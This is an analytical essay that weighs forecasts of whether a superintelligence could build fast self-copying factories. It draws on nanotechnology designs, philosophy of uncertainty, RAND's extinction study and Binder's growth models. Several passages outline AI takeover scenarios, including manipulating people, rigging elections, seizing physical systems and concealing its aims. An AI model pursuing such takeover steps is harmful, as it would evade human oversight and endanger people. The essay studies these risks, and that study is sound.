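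A safety margin in the wall's strength does not protect against faults elsewhere in the device. A cutaway drawing from the Foresight Institute shows 12 pumping stations, each with its own power plant, and a central computer. Freitas relied on earlier analyses for such parts, and nobody has built them. He considered the surface compatible with the human body because it could resemble diamond, which is inert enough that manufacturers already coat some medical devices with diamond-like films. That is a reasonable start, but it does not establish how a body would respond to trillions of these devices circulating in its smallest blood vessels.

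The calculation also leaves out manufacture. At one atom per second, a tool would take about 570 years to assemble a single respirocyte. At a million operations per second, the rate Drexler claims in *Nanosystems*, it would take five hours. One respirocyte would deliver about as much oxygen as 1.4 natural red cells, so replacing the 30 trillion red cells in a human body would take more than 20 trillion respirocytes.

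Freitas has therefore given good reasons to think that a micron-sized tank could hold far more oxygen than a red cell. It is much less certain that a complete respirocyte would work, since that also depends on every other part. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that his exact design might fail for many reasons, but reply that this would not show that every other replacement for red blood cells must fail.

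### The argument from living things

Yudkowsky and Soares cite biology as well as calculated designs for machines. They describe the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, as a general-purpose factory. It reads a strand of messenger RNA and links amino acids in the order that the strand specifies. Porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria all use essentially the same ribosomes and differ because the instructions differ. Some of the resulting proteins help to make other materials, such as the mineral in bone and the lignin in wood. Algae, like every other organism, therefore already contain programmable factories of molecular size.

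The ribosome might also provide a method. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an engineer, or an AI, could use ribosomes to make proteins that serve as tools, use those tools to make smaller and stronger ones, and continue until the tools could place individual atoms. In the abstract of *Molecular engineering* (1981), Drexler proposed a similar path, in which chemists would learn to design proteins and then use them to build machinery that positions reactive molecules exactly. Cells demonstrate the early stages of this route, but they contain no machine that moves individual atoms to build whatever its instructions specify. Yudkowsky and Soares's judgement that such a machine is "almost certainly possible" therefore goes beyond the existence proof.

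They add that living things give only a lower bound, because human machines already surpass them in many ways. Aircraft carry 10,000 times as much as the strongest birds at more than ten times the speed, and transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than the fastest neurons. Evolution proceeds by small changes that must each be useful, so it misses many designs an engineer could find.

These comparisons show that biology is not the limit, but each one measures a single ability. An aircraft carries more than a bird, but it cannot repair itself, feed itself or produce another aircraft. The solar-powered factory would have to copy itself faster than algae and use stronger materials, while still repairing and feeding itself. No human-made machine has yet beaten an organism at some abilities while keeping all the others.

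Living cells are also a poor existence proof for machines made of diamond. The physicist Richard Jones, a critic of Drexler's designs, agrees in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that people will be able to make devices that operate at the level of single molecules, since cell biology provides many examples. But the machines in cells are mostly flexible molecules in water, where heat constantly jostles them and helps them assemble. Drexler's machines are rigid parts that would assemble other rigid parts in a vacuum. The case for rigid machines still depends on his calculations.

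A cautious forecaster could base the lower bound on existing animals instead of diamond nanotechnology, though this bound would be less impressive than Drexler's. The forum post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* starts from animals whose numbers double in one to three days and which quickly turn air, energy and simple feed into large bodies. Its author calls this a "more robust" basis for exploratory engineering than atomically precise manufacturing, and imagines an AI controlling such animals remotely.

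### Many routes and many steps

Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument about methods. They say history suggests there is often "some way to succeed" when a feat is a concrete task, physics is known to permit it, and it doesn't matter how anyone achieves it. Only one attempt has to succeed, as with aircraft. Freitas and Merkle make the same argument about parts in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. If the robotic arm in a proposal has a hidden flaw, a designer can replace it with another, so the proposal fails for lack of an arm only if every possible arm is unworkable.

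The argument can be very strong even when each route to a machine seems unlikely to work. Suppose there are 100 routes, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being workable. The probability that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the probability that at least one works is about 63 percent. With 300 routes, it rises to about 95 percent.

How much extra routes help depends on whether they are independent. Suppose every route needs the same unproven ability, such as making a strong chemical bond at one chosen spot and nowhere else. There is a 10 percent chance that anyone can obtain this ability, and if someone does, each route has a 10 percent chance of working. Each route still has a 1 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of 100 routes works is only about 10 percent, and adding a thousand more would barely change it. If the shared obstacle is the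 only difficulty, 100 routes are no better than one.

Such obstacles have held up many projects. Leonardo da Vinci's ball bearings and chain drives and Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century mechanical computer were workable in theory, but according to Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, both men lacked precisely machined parts. The same chapter describes an ambitious chip project at the American company TRW in the early 1980s, which came to depend on a German firm cooling its glass lenses slowly enough, something the firm could not do.

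A route can also have many steps that all have to work. If there are ten, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of working, the whole route has a 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, chance. Someone who looks at the steps one at a time will find each one likely to work and may overlook how unlikely the whole route is.

Real projects combine the two patterns, because engineers can often find alternatives for a single step. If each of the ten steps has two independent options, each with an 80 percent chance of working, a step fails 4 percent of the time and the whole route works 66 percent of the time. With three options for each step, the route works 92 percent of the time. Freitas and Merkle describe this situation, and it is a good reason not to dismiss a proposal merely because it has many steps. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who supervised Drexler's thesis, gives similar advice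 about reasoning in his foreword to *Engines of Creation*. He compares long-range prediction to building a tall, slender tower, and recommends supporting each important step in several ways before starting the next.

The three-option calculation fails in the same way if all the options for one step share a difficulty. If that step has a 20 percent chance of working, the whole route has at most a 20 percent chance. Judging the solar-powered factory therefore means looking for the step with the fewest independent alternatives. An obvious candidate is placing atoms one at a time to build a rigid structure, since Drexler's rods, Freitas's respirocyte and most of the proposed robotic arms all need it.

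The numbers in these examples are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. They also describe only whether a workable route exists, not whether anyone could find it.

### Hanson's critique and the replies

In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that little in Drexler's *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong, and he agrees that physical law permits manufacturing far beyond today's. But he objects that we can infer little from this about how soon the technology will arrive. Drexler's conclusions, he notes, would hold equally well if technology improved at its present rate for a few more centuries until it reached the limits, or if progress slowed to a tenth of that rate and continued for millennia.

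Hanson's own guess is that engineers came 10 to 30 percent of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years after *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration, which suggests one to three more centuries. Steady progress at those rates would take between 63 and 243 more years, so his figures allow a somewhat earlier date than he gives. They depend on his impression of how far engineers have come, and he asks for more expert estimates.

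Hanson is most critical of Drexler's expectation that the change will be sudden. Drexler expects this because a mature nanotechnology could make things very quickly, but the speed of a finished technology does not determine how quickly it is developed. Hanson answers that modern jets can circle the world in a short time, yet this did not enable the first nation with any industry to take over the world.

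In his 2006 letter, Drexler writes that microelectronics and DNA technologies improved their basic capabilities more than a billionfold in 50 years, and that molecular manufacturing would share this dynamism. A billionfold improvement in that time is a doubling about every 20 months, which is very fast but steady. To get a date from this rate, one would have to know how many more doublings the factory needs. Forecasters with similar views of the physics have disagreed with Hanson about this. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* presents the theoretical models as assurance that molecular manufacturing violates no physical law, but puts its products probably "a few decades away".

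One of Hanson's readers accepts a figure of one to two centuries if human minds do the work, but expects progress to accelerate if machine intelligence plays a large part. Hanson extrapolated his estimate from what human researchers achieved, and a superintelligence would not have to work at their pace.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same reply when they guess that a superintelligence, though perhaps not the first smarter-than-human AIs, could build such machines. The guess assumes that testing would take fairly little time. They say their book does not depend on this guess. Its main scenario assumes no general ability to manufacture with atomic precision, and they think humanity would lose to a superintelligence even without it.

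The argument depends mostly on that assumption. Suppose the factory would take human researchers 200 years, and an AI thinks 10,000 times as fast. If the work were all thinking, the AI would finish in about a week. If one percent of it had to go at the ordinary speed of laboratories and machine tools, that part alone would take two years, and if ten percent did, it would take twenty.

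## The view that possibility says little about capability

Yudkowsky and Soares support their forecast with calculations, examples from biology and a judgement about how much of the work is thinking. Sceptics in the philosophy of technology object to arguments that omit most of this support and go straight from "an AI could do it" to what people should expect or do. They complain that "could" often means only that nobody has ruled the feat out, and that very little follows from that. Sceptics can hold this view without believing that advanced AI will be weak.

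### Arguments from mere possibility

During the debate over nanotechnology, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) named such arguments "mere possibility arguments" in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*. They draw a conclusion from the mere possibility that an action will have certain consequences. For example, one could argue that nobody should develop nanotechnology because it can lead to devices that control people's minds, or that somebody should because it can lead to devices that clear blocked arteries.

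People argue this way partly because the usual methods don't apply. Risk analysts estimate the probability of well-defined dangers from familiar technology, such as a bomb going off by accident. Decision theorists speak of "uncertainty" when the probabilities are unknown. Hansson adds "great uncertainty", in which people may not know their options, the possible consequences or which experts to trust. Forecasts about machines that an AI might build fit this description well, since neither the machine nor its builder exists yet.

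Hansson does not dismiss all mere possibility arguments. He imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and prepares to pull the trigger for fun. There is no reason to think the pistol is loaded, but the visitor should still listen to someone who warns that it might be, because he loses nothing by putting it down. It would be much less reasonable to stop research on drug-carrying nanodevices merely because they might prove toxic after many years, since they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

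People can make an unlimited number of such arguments. Almost any action, or doing nothing, could set off a chain of conflicts that ends in a war. People therefore tend to consider only the possibilities someone has happened to mention, or to pick the ones that favour what they already believe.

One remedy is to replace the claim of possibility with a stronger claim. In a dialogue Hansson invents, a smoker who hears that cigarettes "can" kill him answers that newspapers say the same about eggs and milk. His friend then makes the stronger claim that about half of all smokers die prematurely from smoking. Someone who says that an AI could build the solar-powered factory can likewise strengthen the claim by giving reasons to think that a method exists and that the AI would find it and carry it out in time.

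### Testing a claim about AI

Hansson offers two tests for arguments based only on what is possible. An argument fails the test of alternative effects if the same action might equally well have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. It fails the test of alternative causes if the outcome would be just as possible without the action. An argument that fails either test should not influence the decision.

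Someone might argue that nobody should create a superintelligence because it could build microscopic self-copying factories and use them to wipe out humanity. But it could also use them to stop some other cause of extinction, such as a plague. If nobody can tell which use is more plausible, the argument fails. The possibility of curing diseases would not be enough to offset the argument, because a cure that comes later still helps many people, whereas extinction is final. A defender would have to explain why the harmful use is more plausible, perhaps by describing what the AI would want, and would then be relying on more than possibility.

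The claim only partly passes the test of alternative causes. People might eventually build such factories without AI, which Hanson guesses would take one to three centuries, so the factories' existence at some future date is a poor argument against AI in particular. Their arrival within a few years, under the control of a machine that nobody can stop, depends much more on AI, so the part of the claim about speed and control passes the test.

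Some narrower proposals do worse on the same test. In *For FAI*, a forum post about the role of molecular nanotechnology in arguments about AI, a writer with some background in materials science says that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the Earth by ordinary means, such as manipulating people and rigging elections. Suppose someone wants to restrict laboratory equipment because an AI might use it to build nanomachines and take over. If the writer is right, a takeover would still be possible under the restriction. The restriction might make a takeover less likely, but someone would have to show by how much.

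Hansson's *Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies* makes the tests part of a longer procedure. People collect possibilities that point in different directions, and scientists refute or sharpen the ones they can. After the tests, people judge how serious the remaining possibilities are and look for a course of action that they could defend in retrospect. A possibility is more serious if it is new, has no limits in space or time, or interferes with complex systems. Self-copying factories under an AI's control would meet all three criteria, so people following the procedure would probably keep discussing them. But the tests only compare possibilities with each other, so a claim can pass them all without becoming better evidence of what an AI could build.

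### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) describes how a possibility can turn into a supposed fact within a single sentence. A speaker begins with "if molecular manufacturing becomes achievable in the next 20 to 50 years" and ends by saying that we need to prepare for global abundance, as though the condition had already been met. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

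His clearest example is about ageing. If people could ever defeat ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. That is a fair question about a world where the treatment exists. Under the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. An argument about AI can go wrong in the same way. Perhaps no defence would work against a superintelligence that could build anything physics permits, but that is no reason to think a superintelligence could build all those things.

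Nordmann traces many of nanotechnology's promises to an unexamined belief that whatever is physically possible is also technically possible, meaning that humans can build it. *Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005) quotes a passage from Feynman's 1959 lecture that shows how easily a reader can confuse the two. Feynman says that the principles of physics, "as far as I can see, do not speak against" moving things atom by atom. He then imagines a physicist making any substance a chemist writes down by putting the atoms where the chemist says. Feynman included the words "in principle" and "I think", and a reader who forgets them mistakes the absence of a known objection for a working technique.

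Extrapolating a trend can also lead people to drop the "if". Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words using signals from their brains. The devices had improved from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the draft, at a similar rate of progress the devices might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020.

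Two measurements are too few to support such a date. Speech at 150 words a minute, with five letters to a word, comes to about 6,000 bits a minute on the same scale. The devices would have reached that level by about 2013 if their speed had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, but would have needed more than 600 years if it had kept rising by 9.5 bits a minute each year. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported an implant that let a paralysed woman communicate at 62 words a minute by decoding her attempts to speak. Nordmann was right to distrust the extrapolation, but a bad argument for a capability is not evidence that it will never arrive, and progress was much faster than the steady yearly rise would have been.

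Nordmann also thinks that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that speculation uses it up. Richard Jones recalls in *Against nanoethics* that Nordmann opened his contribution to a meeting on the ethics of human enhancement by saying he wasn't really in favour of studying the subject. Nordmann would rather have ethicists look at existing technologies such as deep-brain stimulation, which already changes patients' moods and movements. He contrasts speculative ethics with the response to global warming, where the public and politicians took care to establish that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, before looking for remedies.

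The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the amount of speculation is irrelevant. In her view, ethicists should work on whatever is most valuable, and a severe enough outcome can be worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely. If they avoided speculative cases, scientific progress would have no ethical guidance and they could not address some of the most important questions in ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation lets people raise questions that might otherwise go unasked.

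Some invented numbers show how Roache's argument works. Suppose that a year of study would prevent 50 units of harm from an existing technology. A year spent on a speculative technology would prevent 10,000 units, but only if the technology arrives. If it has a 1 percent chance of arriving, the speculative work prevents 100 units on average and is the better choice. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the work prevents only 10. The right choice depends on a probability that, if Hansson is right, nobody can yet meaningfully estimate.

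AI gives Roache some support. In 2007 Nordmann used Bostrom's suggestion that people might build intelligent machines within 50 years as an example of something "incredible". Less than twenty years later, in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that his industry's models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Altman has an interest in saying so, but ethicists who had waited for machine intelligence to become credible would have started late. Still, Roache defends only the value of thinking about speculative feats, and a machine may be well worth thinking about even if no AI will ever be able to build it.

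An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School suggests, as a compromise, that ethicists who have to guess at most of a technology's features should draw theoretical conclusions but make no practical recommendations. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who works on technology assessment, takes a similar view. He accepts that large parts of nanoethics are misguided if the critics are right, but he would keep the speculative work as philosophical exploration. He wants its assumptions about the future examined before anyone draws ethical conclusions from them.

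This examination would separate what people have measured or calculated about the solar-powered factory, such as the energy in sunlight and the strength of diamond parts, from what they assume, such as that an AI would need few slow experiments.

### Two rules for what counts as possible

Climate scientists face a similar problem. Curry (2019) explains that people who cannot predict probabilities can still judge some futures possible and others impossible. They need a rule for doing this, and Betz (2009) discusses two in *Varieties of Possibility*. Under "modal inductivism", a future counts as possible only if someone has shown that it is consistent with what we know, whereas under "modal falsificationism" it counts as possible unless someone has ruled it out.

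A modal inductivist would reject the claim that a superintelligence would build, within ten years, a solar-powered diamond factory that doubles every hour, because nobody has shown that a diamond factory could copy itself that fast or that any method of building one would take less than ten years.

Modal falsificationism allows the claim because nobody has found a conflict with known physics. The rule would exclude a micron-thick layer of such factories that doubled every minute, because sunlight could not supply the energy that fast. But it also allows a future in which a superintelligence works on the factory for a thousand years and fails, and it gives no reason to think success is more likely than failure, or less.

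Both rules carry risks, and the stricter one, modal inductivism, is not necessarily more cautious. Its list of possibilities is shortest when a technology is newest, because few people have had time to show that anything is consistent with what we know. Planners who relied on it would assume that an AI could do only what somebody had already demonstrated or worked out, and a capable AI would surprise them. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz 2016) counts neglecting relevant possibilities as a fallacy.

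Modal falsificationism favours vague claims. Nobody can refute the claim that an AI will discover some technology we cannot imagine, whereas a specific claim, such as an hourly doubling time, can be checked against the energy in sunlight. *For FAI* objects that adding nanotechnology to a story about AI makes the story less likely, because an AI with nanotechnology cannot be more probable than an AI alone. A commenter on the post answers that nanotechnology is only one of a dozen technologies an AI might invent or put to new use, and that at least one of them would probably work. This may well be true, but the commenter is no longer specifying which machine the AI would build, so the forecast cannot be used as evidence that an AI could build the solar-powered factory.

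Betz instead proposes using more than one label for things that might happen. His framework allows statements such as "it is possible that this is possible", which is a weaker claim than "this is possible". Copying in a day is possible, because algae do it, but present knowledge supports only the claim that the hourly diamond factory may be possible. This reflects what is known more accurately than either rule does, though it doesn't show how likely an AI is to succeed.

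### RAND's study of extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They took three dangers that people already regard as threats to human existence and examined whether an AI could use any of them to kill everyone, but not whether it would want to.

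The team concluded that this would be very hard for an AI but not impossible. An AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after human society stopped supporting it. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four of these abilities.

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report treats a threat that the team could not rule out as a potential falsification of the hypothesis that AI is not an extinction threat. This uses "falsification" loosely, because only a scenario that is conclusively an extinction threat would refute the hypothesis. The same findings would also have failed to refute the opposite hypothesis, that AI is an extinction threat. The choice of hypothesis therefore set the burden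 of proof, and the evidence was too weak to settle the question either way.

The study improves on a bare "could" by breaking the claim into conditions that people can examine separately. But the team could make its calculations only because it chose dangers that scientists already understand. The results are of little use for judging an AI that invents new technology, which is how AI succeeds in the forecasts that Vermeer calls the most extreme.

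Readers drew opposite conclusions from the same result. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reported that AI "probably won't kill us all", while a reply on the forum LessWrong was titled *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. The LessWrong title is closer to what the team found, because "probably" implies an estimate of the odds, and Vermeer says his team doubted the value of such estimates for policy. A commenter on the reply argues that once people had lost control, an AI could take billions of years to carry out its plans. Time would then hardly matter in the last stage, but someone would still have to explain how the AI gained control.

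### High stakes and the burden of proof

Some people accept that an unrefuted possibility is weak evidence, but would act on it anyway because so much is at stake. Most precautions can be reversed, but extinction is permanent. If people wait for proof that an AI could build a dangerous machine, they may not get it until an AI has built one. On this view, anyone who wants to go ahead should have to show that it is safe.

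Nordmann objects to shifting the burden of proof in this way. He quotes Bostrom's claim that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, is "at least as unwarranted as to make the opposite assumption". Bostrom infers that it is important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann reads him as treating the two outcomes as equally probable just because neither is certain, and compares this with creationists who demand equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. That is unfair to Bostrom, since one can consider a possibility without giving it even odds. But Nordmann is right that ignorance doesn't make a feat probable. A sceptic who says that no AI will build the factory this century also needs reasons, because ignorance doesn't make a feat improbable either.

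Deciding what to do is a different matter, because a precaution can be worth taking against something that will probably never happen. Suppose that a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L, and that a precaution costing C would prevent it in a fraction r of cases. The precaution is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of a million units and a precaution would prevent it half the time. If the precaution costs 5 units, it is worth taking when the chance of disaster is more than 1 in 100,000. If it costs 50,000 units, it is worth taking only when the chance is more than 10 percent. The visitor with the pistol needs almost no evidence to justify putting it down because almost nothing is lost by doing so.

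High stakes therefore lower the probability needed to justify a precaution, but they are not evidence of how probable the disaster is. A disaster that nobody has ruled out might have a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in a trillion. Axios notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill off humanity, and that insiders offer best guesses. A range of probabilities would be enough if it lay entirely above or below the threshold, but as Curry points out, such ranges need credible upper and lower bounds. Raising the stakes doesn't help either, since people can invent possible disasters of any size, including some that the precaution itself might cause.

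Vermeer argues against shutting AI down because of its benefits. He says a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about those benefits, and that people should not give them up to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". But extinction would end the benefits too, while a pause would only delay them, so someone who values them highly might still want a pause. Whether a pause is worth it depends on how much danger it would remove and how much people would lose by the delay, and Vermeer doesn't estimate either in his article.

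His argument is stronger for the precautions he recommends, which include fewer nuclear weapons, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety. Reducing nuclear arsenals and watching for pandemics would protect people even if no AI ever became dangerous, so this work can start before anyone settles what a superintelligence could do. Halting AI development would be a much greater sacrifice, and the case for it depends on how likely the danger is.

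## The view that each technology needs its own estimate

How likely an AI is to cause a disaster with new machines depends partly on how hard those machines are to develop. A nuclear weapon, for example, is harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work. Epoch AI complains that forecasters have studied how capable AIs may become but have rarely worked out how hard the machines would be to develop. It splits Cotra's forecast into two claims. The first is that once AIs can do all AI research, they will soon be far better than human experts. The second is that enough of these AIs could then develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft in a year or two. Epoch finds the first claim quite plausible, partly because of its own research. The second assumes that the main obstacle to such machines is a shortage of very good workers, and Epoch doubts that anyone knows this.

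### Epoch's procedure

Epoch wants some researchers to estimate the difficulty of one technology at a time. They would begin by defining the machine exactly. Epoch's example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. Next, they would state their assumptions about the AIs, such as how many there are, how fast they run and what equipment they can operate. Finally, they would estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the machine, or what resources they would need.

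Once a forecaster states their assumptions, other people can check them. Epoch suggests imagining AIs that can each replace any remote worker while running on one H100, a common AI chip. Elsewhere it imagines a billion AIs. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a billion of them would draw up to 700 gigawatts, which is more than the average electricity consumption of the United States. A forecaster who combined the two assumptions would have to explain where the electricity comes from.

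One of the three objections Epoch answers is that people have already done this work. Economists have estimated how AI would affect world output, but Epoch replies that these estimates may reveal little about when anyone could build a particular weapon or spacecraft. Exploratory engineering comes closer because it produces a detailed design, though it usually leaves out who will do the work and how fast they think. Epoch's example is a study of interstellar probes by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. They took a probe design from the 1980s and a procedure for dismantling planets, and argued from the physics that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. Epoch wants to know how much sooner such a project could start with a large number of AIs working at human speed, or a hundred times faster.

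The time needed to dismantle Mercury would depend heavily on how fast the equipment multiplies. On the EA Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls that Armstrong and Sandberg made conservative guesses about this time. He starts with a colony of a billion kilograms, which would have to grow by 14 orders of magnitude, or about 47 doublings, to match the planet's mass. That would take 4 years if the colony doubled every month and 47 years if it doubled every year. Kokotajlo admits that he ignores limits such as getting rid of heat. These could be severe, because carrying off the second half of Mercury in the final month would take about 2 × 10^23 watts, roughly a million times the sunlight that now falls on the planet.

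Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such studies to be useful. Epoch points to early analyses of space rockets and communications satellites that turned out well, and admits that it chose them for that reason. It adds that showing a plausible route to a machine is easier than saying when the machine will exist. This is true, but the procedure ends with the harder task of estimating how long development takes, and a design for a probe does not show how many prototypes will fail before one works.

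The last objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch answers with a lower bound. If a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter AIs surely could too, even if nobody can predict how. Showing that the expert-level AIs would fail wouldn't rule out success by smarter ones, and Epoch claims only that such a finding would help people locate their disagreement.

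### An economy without workers

Epoch knows of one person, Damon Binder, who has publicly combined a design with explicit assumptions about AI. Binder trained as a physicist and works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) assumes an AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also operate robots. Today, more factories are of little use without people to staff them. If factories could also make their own workers, growth would depend on how fast machinery can produce more machinery.

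Binder estimates this from input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest growth such an economy could sustain.

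An economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. Suppose a machine in a workshop makes one new machine a year, using half a ton of steel, and a machine in a steel mill makes one ton of steel a year. Two workshop machines then use all the steel that one mill machine makes, so two thirds of the machines are making new machines. The stock grows at 67 percent a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in about 12 months. If making a machine took no steel, the stock would double in about 8 months.

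For many industries the same reasoning gives the equation

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of every industry's yearly output, and g is the growth rate. A records the goods each industry uses up, D the equipment it must replace because of wear, and B the equipment it needs for each unit of yearly output. Everything the economy makes goes into further production, with nothing left over for households. Binder solves for the g at which the equation balances with every industry's output above zero.

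In the first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applies this method to 398 American industries, using the production methods of 2017. He replaces workers with computers and, for physical jobs, robots that cost $30,000 each. A robot that did $30 worth of work an hour around the clock would earn back its cost in about six weeks. The table gives the economy's doubling time in months as he adds each complication.

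| Included in the estimate | Staffed day and night, with normal downtime | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 14 | 9 |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 | 15 |

He expects an automated economy to fall between the two columns, so he estimates a doubling time of roughly a year if people reinvest everything.

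In an economy growing this fast, machinery would make up 17 percent of output, compared with about 1 percent in the United States today. Binder therefore estimates that the first doubling would take several years. Electricity generation, for instance, would double in about four years and again in another two. In the second part of the series, investors divert a fixed share of national output into a separate robotic sector, which reinvests everything it makes. This share affects when the sector becomes large, but not how fast it eventually grows. If the sector doubles every 14 months, even ten times as much investment would make it reach a given size only about four years sooner.

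Production methods would also change once labour was cheap. In the third part, Binder removes the offices and services that exist only for human workers, brings average factories closer to the best ones and lets equipment wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy will be a billion times larger by the time it wears out. He also brings back older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery. That would be an advantage if workers cost almost nothing. Together these changes reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months. Binder is most confident about removing the offices and much less sure how flimsy machinery can be and still be useful.

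All these methods exist now or once existed, so Binder can be fairly sure that physics permits them. An engineer who commented on the third part gets a doubling time of about five weeks by shrinking everything in a machine shop to a fifth of its size, arguing that most industrial processes speed up in proportion. That is a much bigger gain than Binder gets from old methods, but nobody has run such an economy.

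### The energy payback bound

Binder calculates that an economy powered by solar panels would grow more slowly than one that burns fossil fuels, because today's panels and the equipment around them take a lot of energy to make. Electricity generation takes about 1.6 years to replace itself, the longest of the industries he compares in a solar economy. He therefore asks in the fourth part of the series how much faster a redesigned system could be.

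The limit comes from the payback time. Suppose a panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and yields 10 MJ a day, so it returns its energy cost in 10 days. If all the energy goes into making more panels, 1,000 panels yield enough in one day for 100 new ones. The resulting 1,100 panels yield enough the next day for 110, and after a week there are about 1,950. If each new panel starts work as soon as there is enough energy to make it, the number of panels N grows according to

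dN/dt = N/10, which gives N(t) = N(0) × e^(t/10)

The stock then doubles every 10 × ln 2 days, or about 6.9 days. In general, the doubling time cannot be shorter than 0.69 times the payback time. This is an upper bound on growth because it assumes that energy is the only constraint.

Delays slow growth further. If L is the time between spending the energy and switching on the panel, and T is the payback time, the growth rate g satisfies

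g = (1/T) × e^(−gL)

With a payback time of 10 days and a delay of 100 days, the stock of panels doubles about every 40 days. Making the panels with a tenth of the energy would reduce the doubling time only to about 20 days. Once machines take little enough energy to make, a builder gains more by shortening delays than by saving energy.

Binder's panel is a plastic film that machines would roll out over the ground and staple down. Manufacturers now build panels to last about 25 years, but his needs to last only one, since by then newer panels would far outnumber the old ones. Two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light strongly, turn sunlight into electricity. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, takes 4.1 MJ to make and delivers an average of 40 watts, or 3.5 MJ a day. The panel alone would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about 1.2 days.

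Delivering the electricity takes far more energy than making the panel. With batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the payback time rises to about 10 days, nearly two thirds of it due to cables, converters and power lines. The system could then double in about a week. Binder's shortest doubling time rises to 13 days when he includes the energy needed to build the factories that make the parts, and to 16 when he also includes construction and processing delays. Across four versions of the design, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even with up to 12 days of transport at every link in the supply chain.

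Parts of the design are unproven. Experimenters have run the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of the 8,760 hours in a year. Binder calculates, however, that simpler catalysts would reduce efficiency only slightly. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings of the world's present power use. Binder suggests getting iodine from seawater and thinks that designs without caesium should be possible.

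A larger limitation is that the redesign covers only one industry. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips, which need longer supply chains, may take longer to multiply than power systems, but he finds them harder to analyse from first principles. If his design works, a shortage of energy would not prevent an economy from doubling within weeks, though other constraints still could.

The bound also shows how hard it would be to double every hour. The solar-powered factory would need an energy payback time of less than 87 minutes. Binder's bare panel has a payback time of 28 hours, and it would still be almost nine hours if making every material took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows. His film is about 85 microns thick, so a faster machine would have to be much thinner. He cannot rule out doubling times of several days for nanotechnology that used energy where it was collected.

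### What Binder's estimates leave out

Binder states many of his assumptions openly. In a reply to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he says he assumes that the research needed to create AI and robot workers is finished, and that an AI worker needs about as much computing as a human brain. The estimate he uses for the brain has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. He writes in his article that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in the first part of the series such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18.

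The tables also average over whole industries, which can hide a shortage of one essential machine. A reader of the first part suspects that advanced computer chips will be the main bottleneck. Binder replies that chips make up only a small share of the equipment the economy needs, and that he is asking how fast an economy could grow after rearranging itself for growth. The reader responds that the answer depends on whether more money can speed up a very complex industry with long lead times. An industry's share of total cost is little help here, because a factory cannot run without an essential part, even a cheap one. Binder acknowledges that he may have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry.

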